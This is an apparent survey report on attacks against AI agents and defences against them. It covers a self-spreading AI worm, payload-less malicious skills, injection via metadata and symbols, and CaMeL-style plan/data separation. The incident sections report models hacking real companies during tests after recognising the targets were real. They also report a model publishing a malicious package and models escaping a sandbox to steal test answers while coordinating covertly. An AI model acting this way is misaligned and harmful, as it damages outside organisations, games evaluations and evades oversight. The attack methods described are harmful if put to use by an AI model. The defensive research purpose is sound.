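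The test network had 33 virtual machines, a mix of Linux, Windows and simulated connected devices. Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. Each run began with one agent that knew nothing about the network, and nobody helped it afterwards.

| Stage | Average number of machines, out of 33 | Success rate of attempts at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the flaw | 31.3 | 82% |
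| Gaining administrator access | 23.1 | 44% |
| Installing a working copy | 20.4 | 88% |

On average, the worm gained control of 70% of the network and copied itself to 62%. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but that is the share of machines whose flaw the worm had identified. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

Most failed break-ins came from faulty attack code rather than a poor choice of attack. Clark estimates in *Import AI 467* that a complete attack, from identifying the flaw to installing a copy, succeeds about 37% of the time. If attempts were independent, three would produce at least one success about 75% of the time. But some machines were much harder to break into than others, and the spread slowed as only those remained.

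Three more flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up public information about them, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can use a new security notice within days may arrive before many companies have installed the fix.

The setting favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and none of the machines ran antivirus software or an active firewall. A real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, and somebody might notice the scanning. Guan and colleagues also gave the model a library of attack guidance and ready-made tools for copying itself, because it made too many mistakes without them.

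The main experiments also did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power, because a shared pool of GPUs processed all its model queries. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm installed both the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats their experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. Isolating infected machines, separating parts of a network and revoking stolen passwords would still interrupt its spread.

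### Intrusions during safety tests

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. In one common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these cases. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

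All four incidents happened in exercises built by the testing company Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
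| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code; 15 real systems ran it | Considered that the internet might be real, then argued itself out of it |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not analysed this case in depth by September |

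Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get money to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email address, then found a free email service instead. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It argued that the models had been misinformed about where they were and had reasonably treated what they found as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

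The revision is based on experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single tool results without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems.

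The same method gave a less reassuring picture of the internal research model, which had stopped in the original run but continued the attack in most of the restarted ones. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so it is unclear how often they would act this way on real systems.

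The open connection and the models' conduct both contributed to the incidents, which Anthropic believes would not have happened on a sealed network. A separate case is evidence that the false prompt was not the only cause of the models' conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

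#### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had exploited a flaw at another company. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026). Google confirmed a similar incident in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, and reportedly took no data. Irregular described the breaches involving Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

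OpenAI's July case does not fit that description. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models broke out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, rather than by finding an open connection. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test.

Agents working on separate tasks had also used the package software as a message board to share passwords and methods, though nobody had told them to cooperate. OpenAI's technical report links this to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access in several groups of machines.

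### Do agents change the economics of attack?

Guan and colleagues argue that agents remove the trade-off between tailoring an attack and spreading it widely. Experts could tailor an attack to a valuable target, but the work was slow and expensive. A worm could cheaply reach thousands of machines, but only those with a particular flaw. An adaptive worm could tailor its attacks as it spreads, and since it runs on stolen computers, each further infection would cost the attacker nothing.

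Criminals already shift some of their costs this way. Anthropic reports that one political hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties and media entirely on stolen keys for AI services. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the traffic appeared to come from them.

Koch more cautiously describes agents as a technology of "attack compression", meaning that they make familiar steps such as phishing and the use of published flaws faster and cheaper without turning every petty criminal into an expert. OpenAI's technical report similarly concludes that its own agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" but make attackers considerably more capable.

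The two views conflict less than they seem to, because cheaper versions of old techniques can change who is worth attacking. An attack is profitable on average if

p × v > c

where p is its chance of success, v the value of what the attacker gains and c its cost. Suppose that p is 5%. At a cost of $5,000, only targets worth more than $100,000 are profitable. If agents cut the cost to $250, the threshold falls to $5,000, and many small firms come within range even though the technique is the same.

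There is good evidence that AI agents make attacks faster and reduce the labour they require. Several investigations describe work that took hours and needed little human attention. Most of the methods were familiar. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests got in through weak passwords and other basic weaknesses, and the 2025 espionage group used standard tools.

However, Koch's account is too cautious about new flaws. Koch forecast that capable attackers were 18 to 36 months away from using AI to find and exploit them, but the Chinese-speaking group was doing so by August 2026, and OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws in July. Although these flaws were of known kinds, a company cannot patch a specific flaw that nobody has reported.

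The evidence that agents have made attacks more profitable overall is much weaker. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Even if each further infection costs nothing, attackers still have to spend money on building the system, checking for findings the AI invented and turning stolen data into money. In the 2025 campaign, a well-funded group attacked about 30 organisations and got into only a few.

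## Attacks that work through meaning and attacks that work through code

The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built installs a program on each machine it takes over, while AgentWorm is only a set of sentences that agents save and repeat. Antivirus software can look for the adaptive worm's files, but AgentWorm's sentences are set-up instructions and look like any others. Defenders would therefore have to detect and remove the two worms in different ways.

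### What "symbolic" refers to

An agent's "symbolic substrate" includes tool descriptions, log lines, tickets, memory entries and messages between agents, but not the model's weights or program code. The term has no settled definition in the literature.

Such text has no effect until something interprets it. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to argue that a mark is a symbol only to some interpreter. For example, the server stores the sentence in the failed login as a string of characters, while the log reader's model treats it as a request from a colleague.

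In neuro-symbolic AI, "symbolic" refers instead to formal rules that work alongside a neural network. For example, the network might recognise the digits in two pictures, and a logic program would then add them. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rules protect a model when an attacker has poisoned its training images. The rules helped when the attacker's chosen answer contradicted the encoded logic, but did little when the attacker only wanted the model to be wrong.

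NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* uses "symbolic" for pictures and emoji-like sequences that a model reads as commands. In one demonstration, pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, world". A cat followed by a document stood for `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file, and a rubbish bin followed by a document led to a file's deletion. A filter that extracts written words from images finds none in these pictures. They are a small part of the symbolic substrate. NVIDIA shows that the attack can work but gives no success rates.

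*What is the AGI in Offensive Security?* (Cho, 2026) uses the broadest definition, in which all hacking is symbol manipulation. It models the target as a machine that takes in and puts out symbols, so any exchange between a hacker and a computer can be written as one finite string. This is true of digital computers, but the definition covers a stolen password and a persuasive email equally well, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

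### Two tests

Two tests better distinguish attacks that work through meaning from attacks that work through code. The paraphrase test checks whether an attack still works after someone rewords its text without changing the meaning. The reader test checks whether it still works if no model reads the text.

| Attack | Does it survive a paraphrase? | Does it work if no model reads the text? | What carries it |
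|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description | Usually | No | Meaning |
| Hijacked coordinator | Usually, if the false report stays plausible | No | Meaning |
| Self-copying instruction | The spread often does; the original message may not | No | Meaning |
| Code flaw in a tool server | No, the exact characters matter | Yes | Code |
| Stolen credential | No, one wrong character makes a key useless | Yes | Access rights |
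| Backdoor in model weights | Only if the trigger is an idea and not a fixed pattern | No | Altered weights |

The backdoor shows why the reader test is not enough by itself. A model has to read the trigger, but the trigger only affects a model that has the backdoor. Deleting the trigger text would leave the backdoor in place, so the owner would have to repair or replace the model.

Owners can also make the opposite mistake. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a "Misattribution Gap", in which people who see an agent misbehave assume the model is at fault and retrain it, although an attack on the agent's memory can produce the same symptoms. If the security team retrained its coordinator's model after the firewall incident, the false note about the backup provider would still be in memory.

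Some attacks need a model to read them but stop working when paraphrased. Chu discusses jailbreaks that end in a string of characters found by automated search. The string need not make sense to a person, and a paraphrase would destroy it. Promptfoo's *Agent Data Injection via Trusted Metadata Spoofing* describes outside text formatted to look like trusted data, such as the name of a code change's author or the identifier of a button on a page. Agents that mistook it for trusted data clicked the wrong button, ran commands or accepted code changes. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested is another example, since it mostly failed once reworded.

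These attacks depend on the form of the text, so a defender can sometimes disrupt them by having another model reword outside text before the agent sees it. Rewording would do little against a false but plausible statement in a ticket, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the falsehood.

Attack text can also still work after it is paraphrased and without any model involved, if it is aimed at a human reader. The phishing email that the chief executive forwarded to a secretary is an example.

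### Text gets in, and permissions do the harm

In most of the attacks on tools and coordination described so far, text enters an agent's context and changes its decisions, and the agent then does the damage with permissions it already had. The attack through the poisoned adding tool used a trusted email server, and the attack through the outsider's log line used the repair agent's access to accounts.

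Truong-Le and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. The nine pairings of entry point and trigger listed from their survey cover 165 attacks. In 119 of these (72%), the attacker inserts text into a tool description, a tool's output, outside content, a prompt, a memory or a message. The other 46 enter through skill packages, which can hold both prose and code, or through the model's weights and related files.

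Still, attacks on tools and attacks through text only partly overlap. The postmark-mcp package was a malicious tool that did its harm through code. A stranger with a stolen key could join a group of agents under a genuine member's identity without persuading anyone. By contrast, the planted memory that recommends a cloud provider works entirely through text, and it needs no special permission because recommending things is the assistant's job.

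A company that sorts its risks only by component will group together attacks that need different remedies. For a malicious tool, the company also has to determine whether the harm comes from the text the tool gives the model or from the code the tool runs. Signatures and code reviews mainly address the code.

### Skills with no malicious code

Some attacks begin as written instructions that the agent itself turns into code. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote skills that contain no program. Each skill describes a harmful procedure in ordinary prose and presents it as a company rule or a routine maintenance step. When the user asks for an unrelated job, the agent loads the skill, writes a program that follows the procedure, and runs it with the agent's own permissions.

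The researchers wrote twelve such skills. Six tried to send the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, to an outside server, and the other six tried to download and run a stranger's program. They paired each skill with 50 ordinary tasks, which gave 600 tests for every combination of three models and three agent products. The tests ran in an isolated environment that recorded what was sent and executed, and an attack counted as a success if the secrets arrived or the program ran.

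| Model | Secrets stolen: OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | Stranger's program run: OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0% | 43.7% | 77.7% | 39.7% | 5.3% | 46.7% |
| GLM-5 | 56.7% | 37.7% | 63.0% | 52.3% | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.0% | 42.0% | 38.0% | 67.3% | 64.3% | 61.7% |

Liu and colleagues interpret these results as an "Alignment-Security Paradox", in which models trained more heavily to follow instructions and rules are easier to deceive. They cite GPT-5.4 mini, which revealed complete secrets most often, at an average rate of 62.1%. But MiniMax-M2.7 ran the stranger's program about twice as often as GPT-5.4 mini, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

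The partial thefts suggest a simpler explanation. In many runs the agent connected to the attacker's server but sent only harmless details, such as the name of the operating system. Adding these runs to the complete thefts gives 82.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, 76.8% for GLM-5 and 84.6% for MiniMax-M2.7. The three models complied about equally often and differed mainly in how often they sent the data the attacker wanted, perhaps because the weaker ones misunderstood the vague prose. The researchers also say that some safety training may have kept the agents from sending the secrets.

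The low success rates for attacks that run a stranger's program in Claude Code are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues credit the product's restrictions, yet the attacks succeeded 64.3% of the time against MiniMax-M2.7 in the same product. How the model evaluates instructions must account for much of the difference. In one recorded refusal, the model identified the prose as amounting to downloading and running unknown code, and stopped.

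#### Scanners and rewording

Two scanners, SkillScan and LLM Guard, flagged none of the new skills. They detected 91.6% and 99.8% of the skills made with an older method, which embeds pieces of code in a skill's documentation. But the 0% is based on only twelve skills from one team. A scanner that caught a fifth of such skills would still miss all twelve about 7% of the time (0.8<sup>12</sup>). Neither scanner uses a capable language model to predict what an agent would do if it followed the text. The researchers propose such a check but did not test it.

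The researchers also took 60 cases in which skills had failed in Claude Code and had a model rewrite the skills over five rounds. With GLM-5 as the target, the success rate was 31.7% in the first round, 5.0% in the third and 28.3% in the fifth. With GPT-5.4 mini, it peaked at 18.3% in the second round and fell to 1.7% in the third. An attack method can therefore still work when reworded, even if a particular version fails. However, as published, the algorithm runs the original skills in the first round before changing them, so part of the 31.7% may reflect luck on a second attempt rather than the rewriting.

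Under the reader test, this attack works through meaning, because no harmful program exists until a model reads the skill. After that, the program runs like any other. A scan at installation happens too early to find the code, but a firewall that blocks unknown destinations could stop the stolen data from leaving. The tests had no such firewall. They also began with the skill already installed, so the percentages don't reflect how hard it is to get someone to install it.

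### Rules that lack context

A rule can block a forbidden command, but an attack through meaning often ends in an allowed one. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured how much this matters by testing a safety system called Nous on harms to the organisation that runs the agent, such as leaked credentials or payments to the wrong person. Nous combines 46 fixed rules, a language model that judges each action, and a final audit of files and sequences of calls.

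On AgentHarm, a set of requests for help with crimes such as writing malware, Nous caught all 176 harmful cases and raised no false alarms. On the 27 attacker goals in AgentDojo, it blocked four (14.8%), and the fixed rules alone blocked one. The researchers had derived the rules from AgentHarm, where attacks use tools such as a command line. AgentDojo's attacks use tools for sending money or email, where a transfer to a thief looks the same as a legitimate one.

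Zhang and Jiang express the problem as coverage:

Cover(D, a) = |E(a) ∩ Ω(D)| / |E(a)|

E(a) is the set of facts needed to judge whether action a is harmful, and Ω(D) is the set of facts that defence D can use. Suppose the repair agent is about to open the firewall to an address. Judging whether this is harmful requires three facts: the address in the call, the request from staff, and the business partner's real address. A rule that examines only the call covers one of the three, however well it is written. The formula helps organise observations, but nobody has shown that detection increases with coverage.

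For comparison, the researchers tested an ordinary language model with a short prompt on the same two benchmarks. It caught 62.7% of the harmful cases in AgentHarm and 59.3% of those in AgentDojo. The researchers conclude that AgentDojo's attacks are no harder to recognise than AgentHarm's, and that the rules failed to carry over to new tools.

The rules clearly failed, but the model's advantage is less clear. On AgentDojo, the model received a description of the attacker's goal, while Nous had to judge tool calls. Objecting to a stated plan to send someone's passport details to a stranger is much easier than spotting the one email that does it. The model also flagged 15.9% of AgentHarm's harmless cases, which would be a nuisance in daily use.

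Zhang and Jiang expected Nous to improve when it was also given the user's request, but its score fell to 8.3%, or one success in 12 tasks. They suggest that a system has to compare the request with the action explicitly, and that adding the request to the prompt is not enough. This is plausible, but 12 tasks cannot establish it. When they removed the surrounding description from the ordinary model's input, its scores dropped to 30.0% on 15 AgentHarm cases and 8.3% on 12 AgentDojo tasks. These samples are also tiny, but the drops are consistent with missing context being the problem.

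The researchers' own benchmark of 300 harmful scenarios gives a more encouraging result. Adding the final audit raised detection of hijacked agents from 43.3% to 93.3%, because the audit could find planted instructions in files after the language model had approved the action. However, the first author labelled every scenario alone, and the researchers built the set after tuning the system. The benchmark therefore shows what Nous was tuned to catch and gives little idea of how well it would detect attacks designed by others.

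### A new class of threat?

Researchers disagree about whether threats carried by text need a field of their own. Those who think so emphasise what happens after the text enters a system. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* treats prompt injection as confined to a single context, and persistence and spread as an additional problem. That problem arises from the model and the surrounding software together, so a test of the model alone would miss it.

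*Frontier Labs Need an Antimemetics Division* proposes testing models in groups of agents that run businesses, review research or post on a copy of a social network. Developers would have one agent introduce an idea and then track where it spreads. If falsehoods or antisocial ideas spread, the developer should treat the model as unsafe to release. Ordinary prompt injection tests do not cover this because they check for a forbidden action, and an idea can spread without one.

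The opposing view is that this is prompt injection against systems that have memory and access to tools. AI Engineer's *AI Security* traces the same weakness from the first instruction-following applications, through systems that retrieve documents, to agents with tools. It concludes that protections for important actions must still sit outside the fallible interpreter, as an old rule requires. The Reformed Analyst's *Agentic Models, Part 2* argues that anyone who feeds unchecked content to a system that can act has created a way to attack it, regardless of the new terms used to describe the problem.

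The continuity argument is stronger for theft and sabotage, where some defenses can work without a theory of how ideas spread. A narrower access key would have prevented the GitHub leak, and a sandbox that discarded file changes stopped AgentWorm every time.

Limiting permissions is a weaker defence where the harm lies in what agents write. Copilot halved the financial figures in a report it was allowed to edit, so permissions strict enough to prevent this would also have prevented the user's task. Removing a hostile web page protects every agent that has not yet read it, but a self-copying text may return from any agent that still holds it. These differences justify new tests and new clean-up procedures, but the text still gets in through the same confusion of instructions and data.

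### "Symbolic payloads" and chatbot personas

In preprints from 2026, Gamb makes the much bolder claim that "symbolic payloads" are a separate class of vulnerability, in which one AI system's language can change another's behaviour through its meaning, without an explicit command. Gamb's proposed defences include quarantine for suspicious text and three tests called Mirror, Breath and Spiral.

The main evidence is a single episode in May 2025. Outputs from an agent built on a Llama model went into a ChatGPT session, and the session's behaviour drifted. Seven of the 12 most severe instances of influence that Gamb identified fell within four days, a rate the preprint describes as 350 times normal.

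That figure is hard to reconcile with the dates. Seven instances in four days is 1.75 a day, so a rate 350 times lower would be one every 200 days. The other five instances would then take about 1,000 days, but the documents behind the framework span only about 16 months. Gamb may have used a different baseline, such as the number of messages. A cluster in one set of conversations also cannot show what caused it, since the user may have changed the subject or looked more closely during those four days. Testing the cause would require a comparison with similar sessions that received harmless text of the same length, with judges who did not know which was which.

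The Morris II worm, which Gamb also cites as independent confirmation, carried an explicit instruction, so it is not evidence that meaning alone can spread between AI systems.

A larger set of observations comes from Reddit, where ChatGPT users, mostly of GPT-4o, began in about April 2025 to post manifestos by chatbot personas they believed they had awakened. Many of the texts focused on spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Some users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat, and longer files meant to restore a particular one. People spread these texts by copying them from a chat to a public page and from there into another chat.

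One person who read through these accounts by hand recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. A few trials of the seeds produced the expected kind of persona about half the time. This is good evidence that the posts exist and resemble one another, but much weaker evidence that the seeds cause the effect. People who tried a seed and got a dull answer had no reason to post it, and a search for spiral-themed posts misses other outcomes. The users may also have wanted such a persona, in which case the model was giving them what they asked for. Some observers call the personas parasites, which assumes that the users did not want them.

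A "viral persona" also kept recurring in the controlled "mind virus" experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues. Successful texts tended to drift towards consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play, with words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes", even when the planted idea was about something else. This makes it more believable that the Reddit users encountered a real tendency of language models rather than inventing the style themselves.

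It is unclear how the style helps a text spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a text could spread without it, and they suggest that models may associate such language with the spread of ideas. Language models also wrote the variants, so some of the style may come from those models. The experiments did not include a person who chose what to copy, whereas every seed on Reddit needed one.

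## Defences and how well they work

Developers have no single fix for these attacks, so they combine defences that act at different points. In the failed-login case, training might stop the log reader from treating the sentence in the username field as fact, or a filter might remove the sentence first. If the plan were fixed in advance, the sentence could not add a step to it. Narrower permissions would stop the repair agent from disabling an administrator's account, and good records would help the team undo the damage.

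### Training models to ignore planted instructions

A developer can train a model on documents and tool results that contain planted instructions, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. This training protects every product that uses the model and needs no extra software. But according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), neither training nor warnings in a prompt give a formal guarantee, and attackers who adapt can still get past them.

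Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of November's Fable 5.2, gives attack success rates for up to 15 attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the test in 37 scenarios, using 1,804 attacks from its public competitions that had worked against several models. Each attack was meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

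| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | – | – | 9.2% |

Attack success rates for most of the other developers' models were between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. With the same number of attempts against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and never when it used ordinary tools.

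These are good results, but they come from attacks developed against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that contestants attacked in the competitions, because contestants tailor their wording to the target, which makes those models look worse. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the 1.0% does not measure how well attacks developed against Fable 5.1 itself would work.

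During the test, Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs on the older model and four of 5,471 on Fable 5.1, so the handovers made little difference to the overall success rate. The whole result depends on five successful attacks. However, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the extra protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to its products.

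According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones. The indirect figure matters more for agents because they read so much text from strangers. OpenAI's test used different attacks from the test of Fable 5.1, so the results don't show which model resists injections better.

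Newer models are not always safer. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked prompt injection less well than before. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for giving this result little prominence beneath a reassuring headline.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Low success rates add up over many attempts, as they did for the failed logins. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At 0.1% per inbox, the attacker would compromise one agent on average and again have about a 63% chance of compromising at least one, which would be enough if any victim will do.

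Repeated attempts on the same target succeed less often than independent attempts would. Figures for two older models show the size of the gap: Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat.

| Model and test | Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
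| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The likely reason is that attacks succeed early on some tasks and never succeed on others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 1.5% would produce no successes in 200 attempts about one time in twenty.

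All of this assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but an attacker who learns from failures can raise that chance. A filter that blocks 99 of 100 known wordings scores 99% on a static test, but an attacker who finds the one it misses can use it every time. Static tests are still useful for finding weak models, since a model that fails against old attacks is unlikely to resist new ones, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

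### Filtering text and actions

Some defences change the text a model reads rather than the model itself. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several. A filtering model can compare incoming text with the user's request and delete anything that looks like a competing instruction. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell where it came from. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the outside text. All three are easy to add to an existing agent, but they depend on a model responding correctly.

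Anthropic's probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as writing that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when a well-trained model is combined with probes and auto mode.

Extra layers of defence add little if the same attacks deceive all of them. In the older results for Opus 4.6, safeguards still left attacks on a graphical interface with a 57.1% success rate after 200 attempts, down from 78.6% without safeguards.

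A filter can also block attacks by blocking nearly everything. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of check on the actions of coding agents:

| Check | Attacks blocked, out of 132 | Harmless actions refused, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| A list of forbidden text patterns | 43.9% | 0% |
| A language model acting as judge | 100% | 98.3% |
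| Fixed rules on permissions, data and system resources | 93.9% | 0% |

The judge was a small model run locally, so a stronger one would probably refuse much less. The comparison still shows why a block rate means little by itself. The same researchers designed the winning system and the test. They later got the system to block every attack, but only after studying the eight it had missed, so that result is weaker evidence of how it would handle new attacks.

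### Separating the plan from the data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues, who built AgentDojo, proposed CaMeL, a design that prevents a model from acting on a deception even when it has been deceived. It develops Willison's 2023 idea of splitting the work between two models. One makes the plan and never sees outside text, while the other reads outside text and has no tools.

Suppose first that a single agent does all of the security team's work, and that an employee asks it to write a ticket about last night's failed logins:

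1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the tool definitions. It has not seen any log lines. It writes the whole plan as a short program:

```python
lines = search_logs(machine="gateway", hours=12)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the failed logins", lines)
create_ticket(title="Failed logins", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the log lines under the name `lines`, with a label recording that they came from outside. The privileged model does not get to read them.
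3. The quarantined model reads the log lines, including the outsider's sentence, and writes a summary. If the sentence deceives it, the summary will state that someone has stolen the administrator's account.
4. The interpreter gives the summary the same label as the log lines. Before it creates the ticket, it checks whether the company's rules allow text with that label to go there.

The program contains no call that disables an account, and nothing in the logs can add one. CaMeL therefore blocks the action the attacker wanted, even if the logs completely mislead the quarantined model. No amount of training can guarantee that result.

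#### What gets past it

The false summary still goes into the ticket, and an employee who reads it may disable the account by hand.

An outsider can also influence a choice that the plan already contains. If the employee had asked the agent to disable any account that the logs showed was stolen, the program would have had to include a call to disable accounts, and the outsider's sentence could trigger it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. A rule could forbid disabling accounts based on log lines, but then the agent could not do what the employee asked.

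CaMeL also leaves a gap by trusting tool descriptions. The privileged model needs them to write the plan, so a poisoned description directly reaches the model that decides what to do. The interpreter also has a known flaw that can make it lose track of a label when outside data influences a value only indirectly, through a condition in the program.

#### When agents pass text to one another

Several agents can each follow CaMeL's rules and still carry out an attack together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants, but someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

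The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with its planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as what its user wanted and planned an extra email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as suspect reaches the next as a trusted order. They also prove that some request can cause it in any such hierarchy that has at least two agents, at least one tool that returns untrusted text, and no limits on agents passing on what their tools return.

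Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of sealed values. In the security team, the two kinds of request could look like this:

```python
# The repair agent's planner reads everything, including the summary
repair_agent("Deal with this finding: " + summary)

# The planner reads only the instruction
repair_agent("Check whether the account in the finding is active",
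             variables={"finding": summary})
```

The interpreter rejects the first request because an instruction must not depend on anything a tool returned. For the second request, the repair agent has to plan a status check without reading the finding, so the finding cannot turn the check into an order to disable the account.

The researchers then divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

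| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Boundary laundering accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL in the middle column, but it was rare. Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all of the measured risk.

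The average overstates what CaMeL adds today, because two older models account for most of the improvement. Fable 5 had little room to improve and GPT-5.5 had none. Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL is probably partly due to its limited ability, as it completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, since contestants in the public competition described earlier broke every model they attacked.

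#### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinator directed four specialised agents. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo tests as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

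Restricting what the agents could tell one another reduced task completion much less. The completion rate with multi-CaMeL was 3.2 points lower than when running CaMeL separately in each agent, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. The margins of error overlapped for every model, so the true loss could be close to zero. These agents worked under a coordinator. The loss might be larger for agents that negotiate as equals or share a memory, but nobody has yet built multi-CaMeL for them.

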